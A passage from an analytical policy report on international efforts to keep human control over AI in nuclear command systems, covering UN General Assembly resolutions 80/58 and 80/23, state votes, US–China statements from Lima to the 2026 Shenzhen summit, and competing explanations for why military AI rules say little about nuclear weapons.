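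On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second general resolution, 80/58, which arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The United States had supported the 2024 text but opposed this one. Its delegation warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom were among the co-sponsors.

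The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) calls them the first gathering of this kind under UN auspices. The Assembly had opened them to companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. It had asked the UN disarmament office to write a summary, but had not asked the participants to negotiate anything.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the states outside it

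The NPT has about 190 parties. It recognizes only states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. These are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The parties normally hold a review conference every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The 2022 conference failed to do so because Russia objected. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the next conference also ended without consensus, in May 2026. No review conference has therefore endorsed the 2022 promise or agreed on any other commitment about AI in nuclear forces.

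The 2026 delegates did at least have access to the General Assembly's nuclear resolution. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the resolution's operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly demands, urges or decides something.

Even an agreed NPT text would not have bound the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. They restated their positions in the First Committee on 30 October 2025 while explaining their votes on other resolutions, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Pakistan's delegate called the treaty "inherently unequal and discriminatory" and rejected any obligation arising from its review conferences. India's delegate ruled out joining as a non-nuclear state. North Korea's delegate called the country's nuclear status irreversible,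 and Israel's argued that the treaty was not in itself a remedy for the security problems of the Middle East. An NPT commitment on AI would therefore leave out both nuclear-armed states in South Asia, where missile flight times are short.

All nine nuclear-armed states are members of the General Assembly, which can adopt a resolution over their objections. But its disarmament resolutions are recommendations, so a state that votes against one can ignore it.

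A different obstacle comes from states without nuclear weapons. Under the NPT, they gave up the right to acquire such weapons, and the five recognized nuclear-weapon states undertook to pursue disarmament. Many non-nuclear states believe the five have not honored that commitment, and are wary of measures that make arsenals safer because such measures can make keeping the weapons seem normal.

Two delegations expressed this concern in 2025 while discussing Japan's proposed resolution on nuclear disarmament. Egypt refused to support any language that could dilute the responsibilities of the nuclear-weapon states. Equatorial Guinea objected to an implied distinction between legitimate and illegitimate nuclear-armed states, and said no nuclear weapons could be responsible or acceptable (United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)).

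The military AI texts are especially open to this complaint because they use the word "responsible" so often. India's delegate had called his country "a responsible nuclear weapons state" a few days earlier, and a document on the responsible use of AI in nuclear command could support that claim. Non-nuclear states still have good reason to want safeguards, as long as they can get them without appearing to accept the weapons. An accidental launch would harm their people too, and even a successful disarmament programme would leave arsenals in place for years.

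### What the Assembly asked for in resolution 80/23

In July 2025, Mexico began consultations to find such wording, and in October it submitted a draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six are parties to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The result was resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" occurs in it four times, and the Assembly affirms in the preamble that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. There are four operative paragraphs:

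1. The Assembly demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that integrate AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies to that effect. These should also rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The states are invited to tell relevant forums how they put the policies into practice, if national security allows.
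3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its 2026 session.

The demand in paragraph 1 is broader than the 2022 promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, because it applies to the systems themselves and the promise covers only "critical" actions. Read literally, the demand covers a program that filters radar data or reroutes messages, even if a government does not consider that step critical. But it uses the word "oversight" where the three governments had promised "involvement", and a person can oversee a system without taking part in what it does. The Assembly does not define control or oversight.

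Governments may have found paragraph 2 harder to accept, because it asks them to publish a policy. It is also unclear which governments it covers. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon States" means the five that the treaty recognizes. On that reading, the Assembly is not asking India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan to publish a policy, although the demand in paragraph 1 applies to their systems too.

In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of two existing promises: the November 2024 joint statement by China and the United States, and the 2022 wording, which it attributes to France and the United Kingdom without mentioning that the United States had made the same promise. It also takes note of resolution 79/239, one of the few formal links between the general debate on military AI and the nuclear one.

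### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates the vote to 6 November, but on 3 November delegates were explaining how they had voted, and the chair had scheduled the vote for 31 October. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

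RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan were not among the nine opponents, so China abstained, and India and Pakistan did too if the paper's term covers all nine nuclear-armed states. The table compares this vote with the one on the general resolution.

| State | NPT status | Military AI in general (80/58) | AI in nuclear command (80/23) |
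|---|---|---|---|
| China | Nuclear-weapon state | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained (inferred) |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | Co-sponsored | Against |
| Russia | Nuclear-weapon state | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Nuclear-weapon state | Co-sponsored | Against |
| United States | Nuclear-weapon state | Against | Against |
| India | Never joined | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained (inferred) |
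| Israel | Never joined | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | Against | Against |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Co-sponsored | Abstained (inferred) |

Klare presents the US vote on the nuclear text as consistent with the country's general hostility to international controls on AI. That may explain the US vote, but it cannot explain why France and the United Kingdom voted the same way. Both had co-sponsored the general resolution, so they must have objected to something in the nuclear text.

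*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation in India, describes a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. This fits the nuclear-armed states, none of which voted for the AI resolution, but the non-nuclear states were less united. Japan and Australia both rely on American nuclear protection, yet Japan abstained and Australia voted in favour. A resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons passed on the same day by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. The AI resolution passed with a majority of almost the same size, but with far fewer votes against and far more abstentions. Apparently, many governments that reject the ban were unwilling to vote against human control.

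### The case for the resolution and the case against it

Presenting the draft, Mexico's delegate described the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only guarantee against their dangers and asked states to read the whole text in that light. The delegate argued that the Assembly had to start dealing with AI in nuclear command because delay would increase the risk of a catastrophe. The draft would cost nothing and create no new process. Earlier in the session, Mozambique's delegation had made a more technical point, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*: "Most of today's safeguards predate the age of algorithmic warfare".

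Australia gave reasons that a nuclear-armed state might find easier to accept. Its delegate saw the resolution as a signal that other countries expect human control of any decision to use nuclear weapons and openness about nuclear doctrine. Australia also saw the text as support for what China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised. It would have liked the text to say more about the benefits of AI. Japan wanted this too, and gave it as its reason for abstaining. The preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification.

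Russia made the fullest case against the initiative. Its delegate objected to separating the nuclear uses of AI from strategic stability as a whole, and wanted the matter discussed primarily among states that have nuclear weapons because it is so sensitive. He also called the initiative "clearly premature", arguing that states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations.

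The complaint about definitions is sound, because neither the Assembly's resolution nor more than ten years of autonomous-weapons talks has settled what human control requires. Switzerland voted in favour but criticised the text for taking no account of what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Yet the lack of a definition is a reason to start work on one, as paragraph 3 calls for. Russia also voted against the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI in general that same day, so it is hard to see which UN process it would trust to define the terms.

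France delivered a joint explanation of vote for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. Relying on Russia's point about definitions would have undermined the three countries' own promise, which leaves the same terms undefined. They more likely objected to the other differences between the two texts, which are the wider reach of the demand, the call to publish policies and the repeated references to elimination. Of the remaining nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan explained their votes, while Israel and North Korea do not appear in the list of explanations compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will (*Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025)).

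Some governments asked for separate votes on parts of the text. The Assembly approved a preambular paragraph on the technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunction, intrusion and hallucination, by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. Switzerland had abstained on it in the committee. Its delegate thought the paragraph confused ordinary digital risks with those specific to AI and might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The criticism is reasonable because, in the systems documented so far, an error would have to get past human operators, and usually a second sensor, to cause an incident.

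Mexico had softened the draft to win over the nuclear-armed states, and some supporters thought it had given up too much. Egypt's delegate regretted that the text had lost a considerable part of its ambition on disarmament, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. The concessions may still have helped with other governments. Switzerland said the changes had broadened support, and Japan praised them but abstained.

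RSIS considers the resolution a key platform for further dialogue on human control. For now, the resolution only provides a place on the agenda of a body that already meets every year. Eight states voted against the paragraph providing it, and 44 abstained.

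## The Biden–Xi statement on human control and what followed

On 16 November 2024, two months before Joe Biden left office, he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They met in Lima, Peru, during an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made that statement before, according to a transcript from The White House (2024). The statement was much shorter than the Assembly's resolution on the same subject, which China declined to vote for a year later.

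### Two readouts and one shared clause

Each government published its own readout, or summary, of the meeting, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reprints both. The clause on nuclear weapons is almost identical in both readouts. In the American one, the presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and in the Chinese one they "stressed" that need.

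The two readouts differ more in the text around the nuclear clause. In the American one, the presidents also call for careful thought about the risks of military AI and for its development "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout lacks this sentence and the American references to AI risks and AI safety, but it includes those to international cooperation and "AI for good". China is unlikely to have objected to prudence, because its 2021 position paper had urged the major powers to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Chinese officials may simply have written a shorter paragraph. Still, of the two military statements, only the nuclear clause appears in both readouts.

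Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) described the clause as a choice between humans and machines. The clause does not mention AI, and neither did the 2022 working paper. The connection comes from the surrounding paragraph, which is about AI in both readouts.

The Lima clause covers much less than the 2022 wording, which applies to all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. For example, a program might compare satellite and radar data and report to the president that missiles are on the way, with no analyst checking the report. The 2022 wording rules this out if the government counts the step as critical, because software alone has informed the decision. The Lima clause allows it, because the president still decides. One could argue that a president who relies on an unchecked machine report isn't really in control,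 but that depends on how control is defined, and neither readout defines it.

Both wordings rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. The Lima clause does little more, and it refers to a "need" where the three Western governments had written "we will maintain". WUTC (2024) reported that Sullivan presented the clause as an important first step. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment earlier in 2024, describe it in nearly the same words in their interview with War on the Rocks and add that much work remains.

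### How the clause came about

Nuclear officials in Washington were not eager to take up AI. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that people in the field asked why they should bring it into nuclear policy when they had so many other problems, including how many weapons the country needed and delays to expensive modernization programmes.

Nonetheless, in early May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the State Department, said publicly that the United States would welcome a statement from China and Russia like the one it had made with France and the United Kingdom.

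By then Washington and Beijing had opened two sets of talks, one on nuclear arms control and one on AI. At the arms control talks in November 2023, the Americans pressed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and got little. China later suspended these consultations, citing US arms sales to Taiwan, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Biden and Xi had agreed to the AI talks at a summit in Woodside, California, also in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk and safety, according to a statement from The White House (2024). The Chinese side included the country's internet regulator and its industry ministry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the AI talks modest.

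The two countries thus made the promise about nuclear weapons after their nuclear talks had stopped, while their AI talks were continuing. This probably made it easier for China to agree. Beijing resists nuclear arms control with Washington on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller, and it could endorse human control without conceding anything about the number of its weapons.

### China and India after Lima

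China's official statements on military AI became more explicit about nuclear weapons after 2021, then less so. The 2021 paper dealt with military AI in general. At Lima, Xi accepted a sentence that named nuclear weapons. The government's 2025 white paper on arms control refers to human control of "relevant weapon systems" without specifying whether these include nuclear weapons. It does not withdraw the Lima clause, but a government that wanted to build on that clause could easily have repeated it.

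On nuclear risk, the white paper repeats an older Chinese proposal that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council promise never to use nuclear weapons first. ECFR notes that critics consider such a pledge unenforceable and possibly counterproductive. It would also not resolve the software question, since a state that had promised to fire only in retaliation could still act on a false report of an attack.

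India's position became clearer on 19 October 2026, when its delegate Manish Tewari told a UN disarmament debate that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". This official statement has the same narrow scope as the Lima clause. Tewari acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", but he made no commitment about systems that inform the decision. The headline of the News India Times article, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), includes the term "human-in-the-loop", which is more technical than any term in the remarks the article quotes from him.

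India prefers other ways to reduce the danger. Since 1998 it has sponsored a UN resolution that criticises "hair-trigger" alert postures, and it wants states to take weapons off high alert. Tewari said India was also ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement. Lower alert levels would help a leader facing a doubtful warning more than another promise of human control would, because the leader would have time to check the warning.

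### The dialogue and the incident channel of 2026

The second Trump administration seems to have kept the basic US position that a human decides. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, General Cotton promised the Senate that a human would be in the loop. The administration has been hostile to international rules on AI. It voted against both of the Assembly's military AI resolutions in 2025, and Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He has been more willing to deal with China directly.

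Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Unofficial contacts helped prepare for the dialogue. Reuters reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts, sounded out Chinese counterparts on US proposals. Chinese experts had also been asking for official talks. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving them, in remarks collected by the newsletter aisafetychina, which stresses that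 such views are not government policy.

Some American analysts wanted to keep the new dialogue away from anything like arms control. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended that the two countries exchange technical good practice on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, without negotiating anything. They pointed out that the 2024 Geneva meeting had stalled, and wanted each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts. Talks about reliability could help engineers who work on missile-warning systems, but would not commit either government to anything about those systems.

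In September Xi came to Washington, and the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange was due by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel but called the subject AI. The fact sheet also uses the phrase "strategic stability" to describe the relationship between the two countries as a whole, whereas in nuclear policy it means that no state has a reason to strike first or build up its arsenal.

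Neither announcement mentions nuclear command, and the dialogue is unlikely to cover it because the people in charge, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, are economic officials. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue as a way for the two countries to notify each other of threats related to AI. The announcements do not define an "incident", so they do not expressly exclude a false missile warning caused by software. But to report one, a government would first have to discover that software was to blame and then admit a flaw in its nuclear forces to the rival those forces are meant to deter, perhaps within minutes.

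Older arrangements suit that purpose better. The United States and Russia each run a nuclear risk reduction centre that exchanges notifications with the other around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the United States used this link to assure Russia that American defensive measures were not aimed at it. China has no such centre. ECFR suggests that it set one up and join an agreement to give notice of missile launches, as it already does with Russia. A warning crew that knew about a test in advance would be less likely to mistake it for an attack, whether people or software read the sensors. At the September summit, the United States and China also dealt with a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum is more relevant to the nuclear problem than the AI channel is, though it is not specifically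 about AI.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where President Vladimir Putin joined them for their first three-way summit. For some weeks beforehand, it had seemed they might agree on AI in nuclear command. Working teams were discussing a joint commitment to prevent automated decisions on nuclear use, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*.

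Russia was reportedly the reluctant party, because formal limits on nuclear command systems could restrict its military freedom of action. No named Russian official said this, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said publicly only that "a broad range of issues is possible". The report is consistent with Russia's official position at the UN, where its delegate had called a commitment on the subject premature.

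The discussion on ChinaTalk suggests a motive. The former US officials who took part consider an automated nuclear chain of command unnecessary for the United States but not for Russia, which inherited the Perimeter system from the Soviet Union. This is an American view of Russian interests. The Russian defence ministry's own researchers have been wary of current AI models, so Moscow may want to keep the option to automate without planning to use machine learning for it.

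The three leaders issued a short declaration that reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. AI does not appear in the full text, which Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) printed in Greek. The obvious explanation is Russian caution, but no government has confirmed it. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, dismissed three-way nuclear negotiations as neither fair nor realistic for now. The promised dialogue could still take up AI if the three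 countries schedule it.

Trump and Xi discussed AI separately. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times reported his account in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding he described would cover a nuclear strike, which is plainly a major military operation, as well as large conventional attacks, which the Lima clause leaves out. But having a human "involved" is weaker than human control, and Bessent spoke only of launching an operation. Like the Lima clause, the understanding would therefore allow an unchecked warning program.

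The evidence for the understanding is also weaker. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is one leader's proposal, and it concerns AI in general. At Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the same clause within a day. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI at a press conference but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

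Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that such understandings still do not define which decisions must stay with people. Without that definition, he argued, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than an opponent. Liao also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

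The Shenzhen meeting may have been the exchange that the two governments had promised for November. The Korea Times had interpreted the September fact sheet that way. Accounts of the meeting mention no separate session of AI officials and no use of the incident channel.

### Talks among the five

The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT, often called the P5, also have their own forum for nuclear questions. In January 2022 their leaders issued a joint statement, which TASS published in Russian as *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны*. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war, and each state said it intended to maintain and strengthen its national measures against unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A launch caused by faulty software would be unintended, so Russia and China have in a sense already promised to guard against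 one. The statement does not mention AI or describe the measures. China and Russia did not join France, the United Kingdom and the United States in their promise on human control seven months later.

The five may since have begun discussing AI. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, the Arms Control Association reported in November 2026 that they were holding closed consultations on strategic stability and AI risk within the NPT review process. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and it is unclear from its summary how far the talks have gone or whether they cover nuclear command. Nuclear command would fit better in these consultations than in the US–China dialogue, because they are already about nuclear weapons and include Russia. China, France and the United Kingdom have also long preferred this forum for nuclear talks. The forum does not include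 the other four nuclear-armed states or the non-nuclear states that brought the question to the General Assembly.

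## Why nuclear weapons were left out: the explanations compared

Diplomats and researchers give six main reasons why the rules for military AI contain so little about nuclear weapons:

- The field began with autonomous weapons.
- Nuclear officials saw no problem, or had more urgent ones.
- Secrecy shuts out the people who usually help to write AI rules.
- Nobody can verify a limit on software.
- Nuclear-armed states expect to gain from AI, or fear falling behind.
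- No forum has the right members.

All six explanations could be true at once, so it helps to ask which of five events each can account for: the near silence until 2022, the American deletion of the human-control sentence in 2023, the sentence's return at Seoul in 2024, the votes against resolution 80/23 in 2025, and the sentence's absence from the A Coruña text in 2026.

### An agenda inherited from autonomous weapons

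Until about 2023, according to Bruun and colleagues, governments discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons. In 2025 delegates in Geneva were still debating whether such a weapon had to identify its targets as well as select and engage them, or whether selection already included identification, but neither definition would cover missile-warning software.

The two subjects also had different origins. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) traces work on autonomous weapons to the ethical and operational problems of machines that attack by themselves. Interest in nuclear AI came later, mostly from governments modernizing old nuclear equipment.

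Even people who want to widen the field tend to start from targeting. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that oversight should depend on how a system behaves, not on whether someone calls it autonomous. They would include software that only advises on the use of lethal force. Yet their test still requires a role in targeting and applying force, and their list of 26 military AI systems includes several command and intelligence programs but no nuclear warning or command system.

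If this inheritance were the only cause, nuclear weapons should have entered the texts with little resistance once the agenda widened. To some extent they did, in the Blueprint, a year after the first broad texts. But the American draft of February 2023 already contained the sentence on human control, and officials removed it after consulting allies, so they had not overlooked the subject. The inheritance therefore explains the silence before 2022 well, but little of what happened later.

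### Officials who saw no problem

In a ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi recalled that nuclear officials had "a lot of other problems", and Chris McGuire gave a similar account. McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, was working at the White House in mid-2021, when a national commission on AI had just recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. He suggested that the United States promise not to use AI for such decisions, and he remembers the Pentagon's reaction as "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review nevertheless included a sentence keeping a human in the loop. McGuire thinks it was included almost because the Pentagon had "bigger fish to fry".

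Inattention of this kind leads to few texts but also to little opposition, so one determined official can easily get a sentence adopted. That fits what happened in 2021 and 2022, but it cannot explain why six nuclear-armed states voted against a resolution in 2025.

Governments' confidence that they already keep nuclear weapons under human control has outlasted their inattention to the issue. France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), delivered also for the United Kingdom and the United States, calls human control a "long-standing commitment" and repeats the 2022 wording in full. The second Trump administration thereby endorsed a promise that the Biden administration had made. Governments that believe they already keep such a promise see little need for further rules. But confidence alone would more naturally lead to a yes vote, since a confident government gives up nothing by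 agreeing.

Shanahan offers a more charitable explanation. He finds few studies covering the full range of systems that influence nuclear decisions, and attributes this to the complexity of the task and the small role AI has played so far. If specialists have barely surveyed the subject, it is unsurprising that diplomats have not written detailed rules for it.

### Secrecy

The general debate on military AI is unusually open. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) describes REAIM sessions led by people from outside government, and consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago before the Seoul summit. The UN also invited written views from industry and scientists.

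Nuclear programmes cannot work this way. Su and colleagues write that even within governments, only a privileged few have access to them. The systems differ from country to country, and so does the meaning of the term NC3. In their later study, they note that in China it refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition is much broader. An outsider drafting a testing standard for "NC3" would not know what the Chinese or the Americans were supposed to test. The NPT's non-proliferation obligations also legally limit how far states can work together on the safety of nuclear weapons.

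One would therefore expect states to accept general promises, which reveal nothing, and to avoid technical measures or carry them out themselves. The texts mostly fit this expectation. The Blueprint has a nuclear principle but does not connect that principle to its practical measures. The US declaration lets only a state's own personnel audit a system. The A Coruña document, the most practical of the REAIM texts, does not mention nuclear weapons.

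The human-control sentence is the exception. Secrecy cannot explain why states dropped it in 2023 and accepted it in 2024, because it disclosed no secrets in 2022 and would have disclosed none in either later year. Repeating it at A Coruña would not have disclosed any either.

The exclusion of outside experts is also a weaker explanation than it first appears. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe AI researchers as largely isolated from military governance of every kind. Afina and Persi Paoli find that many technical groups never hear about the UN's calls for submissions, and that nobody can tell how much the submissions affect the results. But outsiders also had limited influence on the rules for conventional military AI, and those rules still contain provisions on testing, audits and training. The larger obstacle is that insiders describe their own systems only to close partners, as the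 United States and the United Kingdom do under a 1958 nuclear agreement.

### Limits that nobody can check

Verification is a related problem. Adding AI to a weapon system may not change anything visible from outside, and it is even harder to establish how much the software influenced a particular decision. Su and colleagues consider the access that inspectors would need in nuclear forces "practically impossible", even among cooperating states. Saltini argues that the problem applies to promises as well as treaties, because there would be no simple way to confirm a declaration by all five recognized nuclear-weapon states that humans had the final say. A government that kept to a limit could not know whether its rival was doing the same.

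This is a good reason not to negotiate a binding treaty limiting AI in nuclear command, and no state has proposed one. But it does little to justify leaving nuclear weapons out of texts that do not provide for inspections, since governments have accepted several promises on human control that nobody can verify, including the 2022 wording and the Lima clause.

The critics of resolution 80/23 did not rely on the argument about verification either. Russia complained about definitions, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States about the treatment of AI's benefits. India is the clearest example. In a single speech, recorded by the United Nations, its delegate criticized voluntary halts in the production of nuclear weapon material as "reversible, and not verifiable", then explained India's abstention on the AI resolution without mentioning verification. The critics probably left verification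 out because the resolution gave inspectors nothing to check. They surely would have raised it if the sponsors had proposed technical limits.

### Advantage and the fear of falling behind

Nuclear-armed states also have reasons to keep their options open. Saltini points out that they need to replace ageing equipment anyway, and that some may see AI as a way to make up for weaknesses elsewhere in their forces. A government that worries about missing a stealthy first strike will also want faster warning. Su and colleagues argue in their later study that a government that thinks a rival is ahead may automate more of its own nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning, which gives the rival similar reasons to respond.

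Dawn, reporting from the A Coruña summit, describes governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which all would do better if everyone held back but none wants to hold back alone. Klare connects the American votes at the UN to President Trump's talk of a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025) attributes the lack of oversight in Washington and Beijing to the same competition. Both governments say little about AI in their nuclear command systems, and on this view some of that secrecy results from their rivalry.

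If governments are protecting an expected advantage, they should resist a text more strongly the more it would restrict them. The record roughly fits this. China accepted the narrow Lima clause but did not endorse the Blueprint, whose wording is broader. Four nuclear-armed states endorsed the Blueprint, but none of the nine voted for resolution 80/23, which is broader still. Russia has accepted none of the three. The pattern is only suggestive, because the texts also come from different forums and differ in their language on disarmament.

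Government statements from 2025 suggest the same explanation. France, the United Kingdom and the United States raised only one objection to the resolution, that it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They did not mention its wider reach or its call to publish policies, though either would have been a more obvious complaint. India's delegate said that AI might improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatize a whole technology. McGuire, who favoured a promise on human control, considers it "profoundly wrong" to demand that nuclear command use no AI, because he expects large benefits for early warning.

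But the states that made the complaint about benefits did not all vote the same way. Australia and Switzerland voted in favour, India and Japan abstained, and the three Western nuclear powers voted against. The demand applied to the nuclear powers' own command systems, which gave them a stake that Australia and Switzerland did not have. The nuclear powers may have chosen the least awkward of several objections.

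The United States' broader hostility to international rules on AI does not extend to every UN discussion of technology. At the same session, it joined the consensus on a resolution about the security of information and communications technologies, according to its *Explanation of vote after the vote*. This suggests that much of the American resistance is due to AI itself and the competition over it.

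Expected advantage explains the 2025 votes better than the other explanations do, but it does not fit the 2023 deletion. The United States had already made the promise it deleted, as had France and the United Kingdom, and most other US allies have no nuclear forces that AI could improve.

### Divided forums and the deletion of 2023

No existing forum that deals with nuclear weapons both includes all nine nuclear-armed states and can bind them. Su and colleagues add that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states might think any limit agreed under the NPT would put them at a disadvantage to the four nuclear-armed states outside it.

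If the lack of a suitable forum were the main obstacle, agreement should follow when the right states meet. Two of them did agree at Lima in 2024, but when the leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a declaration on nuclear war at Shenzhen in 2026, it did not mention AI. A broader forum also exists in Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an initiative launched by the United States that includes officials from more than 40 states, among them nuclear-armed states inside and outside the NPT. Su and colleagues think it could allow frank discussion of the risks but is unlikely to produce a consensus. States also choose their forums, so a government that dislikes a proposal can always claim that it belongs in a different one.

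Nuclear and non-nuclear states disagree about more than which forum to use, and their disagreement is the most plausible explanation for what happened in 2023. The Seoul version kept the core of the sentence that the United States had deleted, but it added a clause on disarmament and did not specify who had to maintain the control. A government without nuclear weapons could therefore support it without appearing to approve of anyone's arsenal or accepting a duty over weapons it did not have.

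This is an inference from the wording. The only official account is Bonnie Jenkins's remark that more discussion was needed, and that discussion may have taken place by the Seoul summit. The group of governments was also different. Still, secrecy, verification and military competition had hardly changed in those ten months, so none of them can explain why the two outcomes differed.

Adding disarmament language has limits as a remedy. Resolution 80/23 refers to disarmament repeatedly, and it won no votes from nuclear-armed states. The three Western nuclear powers did not object to that language when they explained their vote, but in the same speech they complained that other resolutions misrepresented the balance of obligations in the NPT. One reference to disarmament seems to have reassured non-nuclear governments with little downside, while several may have made Resolution 80/23 harder for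 nuclear-armed governments to support.

None of the six explanations fits the omission at A Coruña in 2026 well. Most of the governments involved already had a sentence that could have been copied, and no public account explains why the drafters didn't copy it.

### The case that nuclear safeguards already suffice

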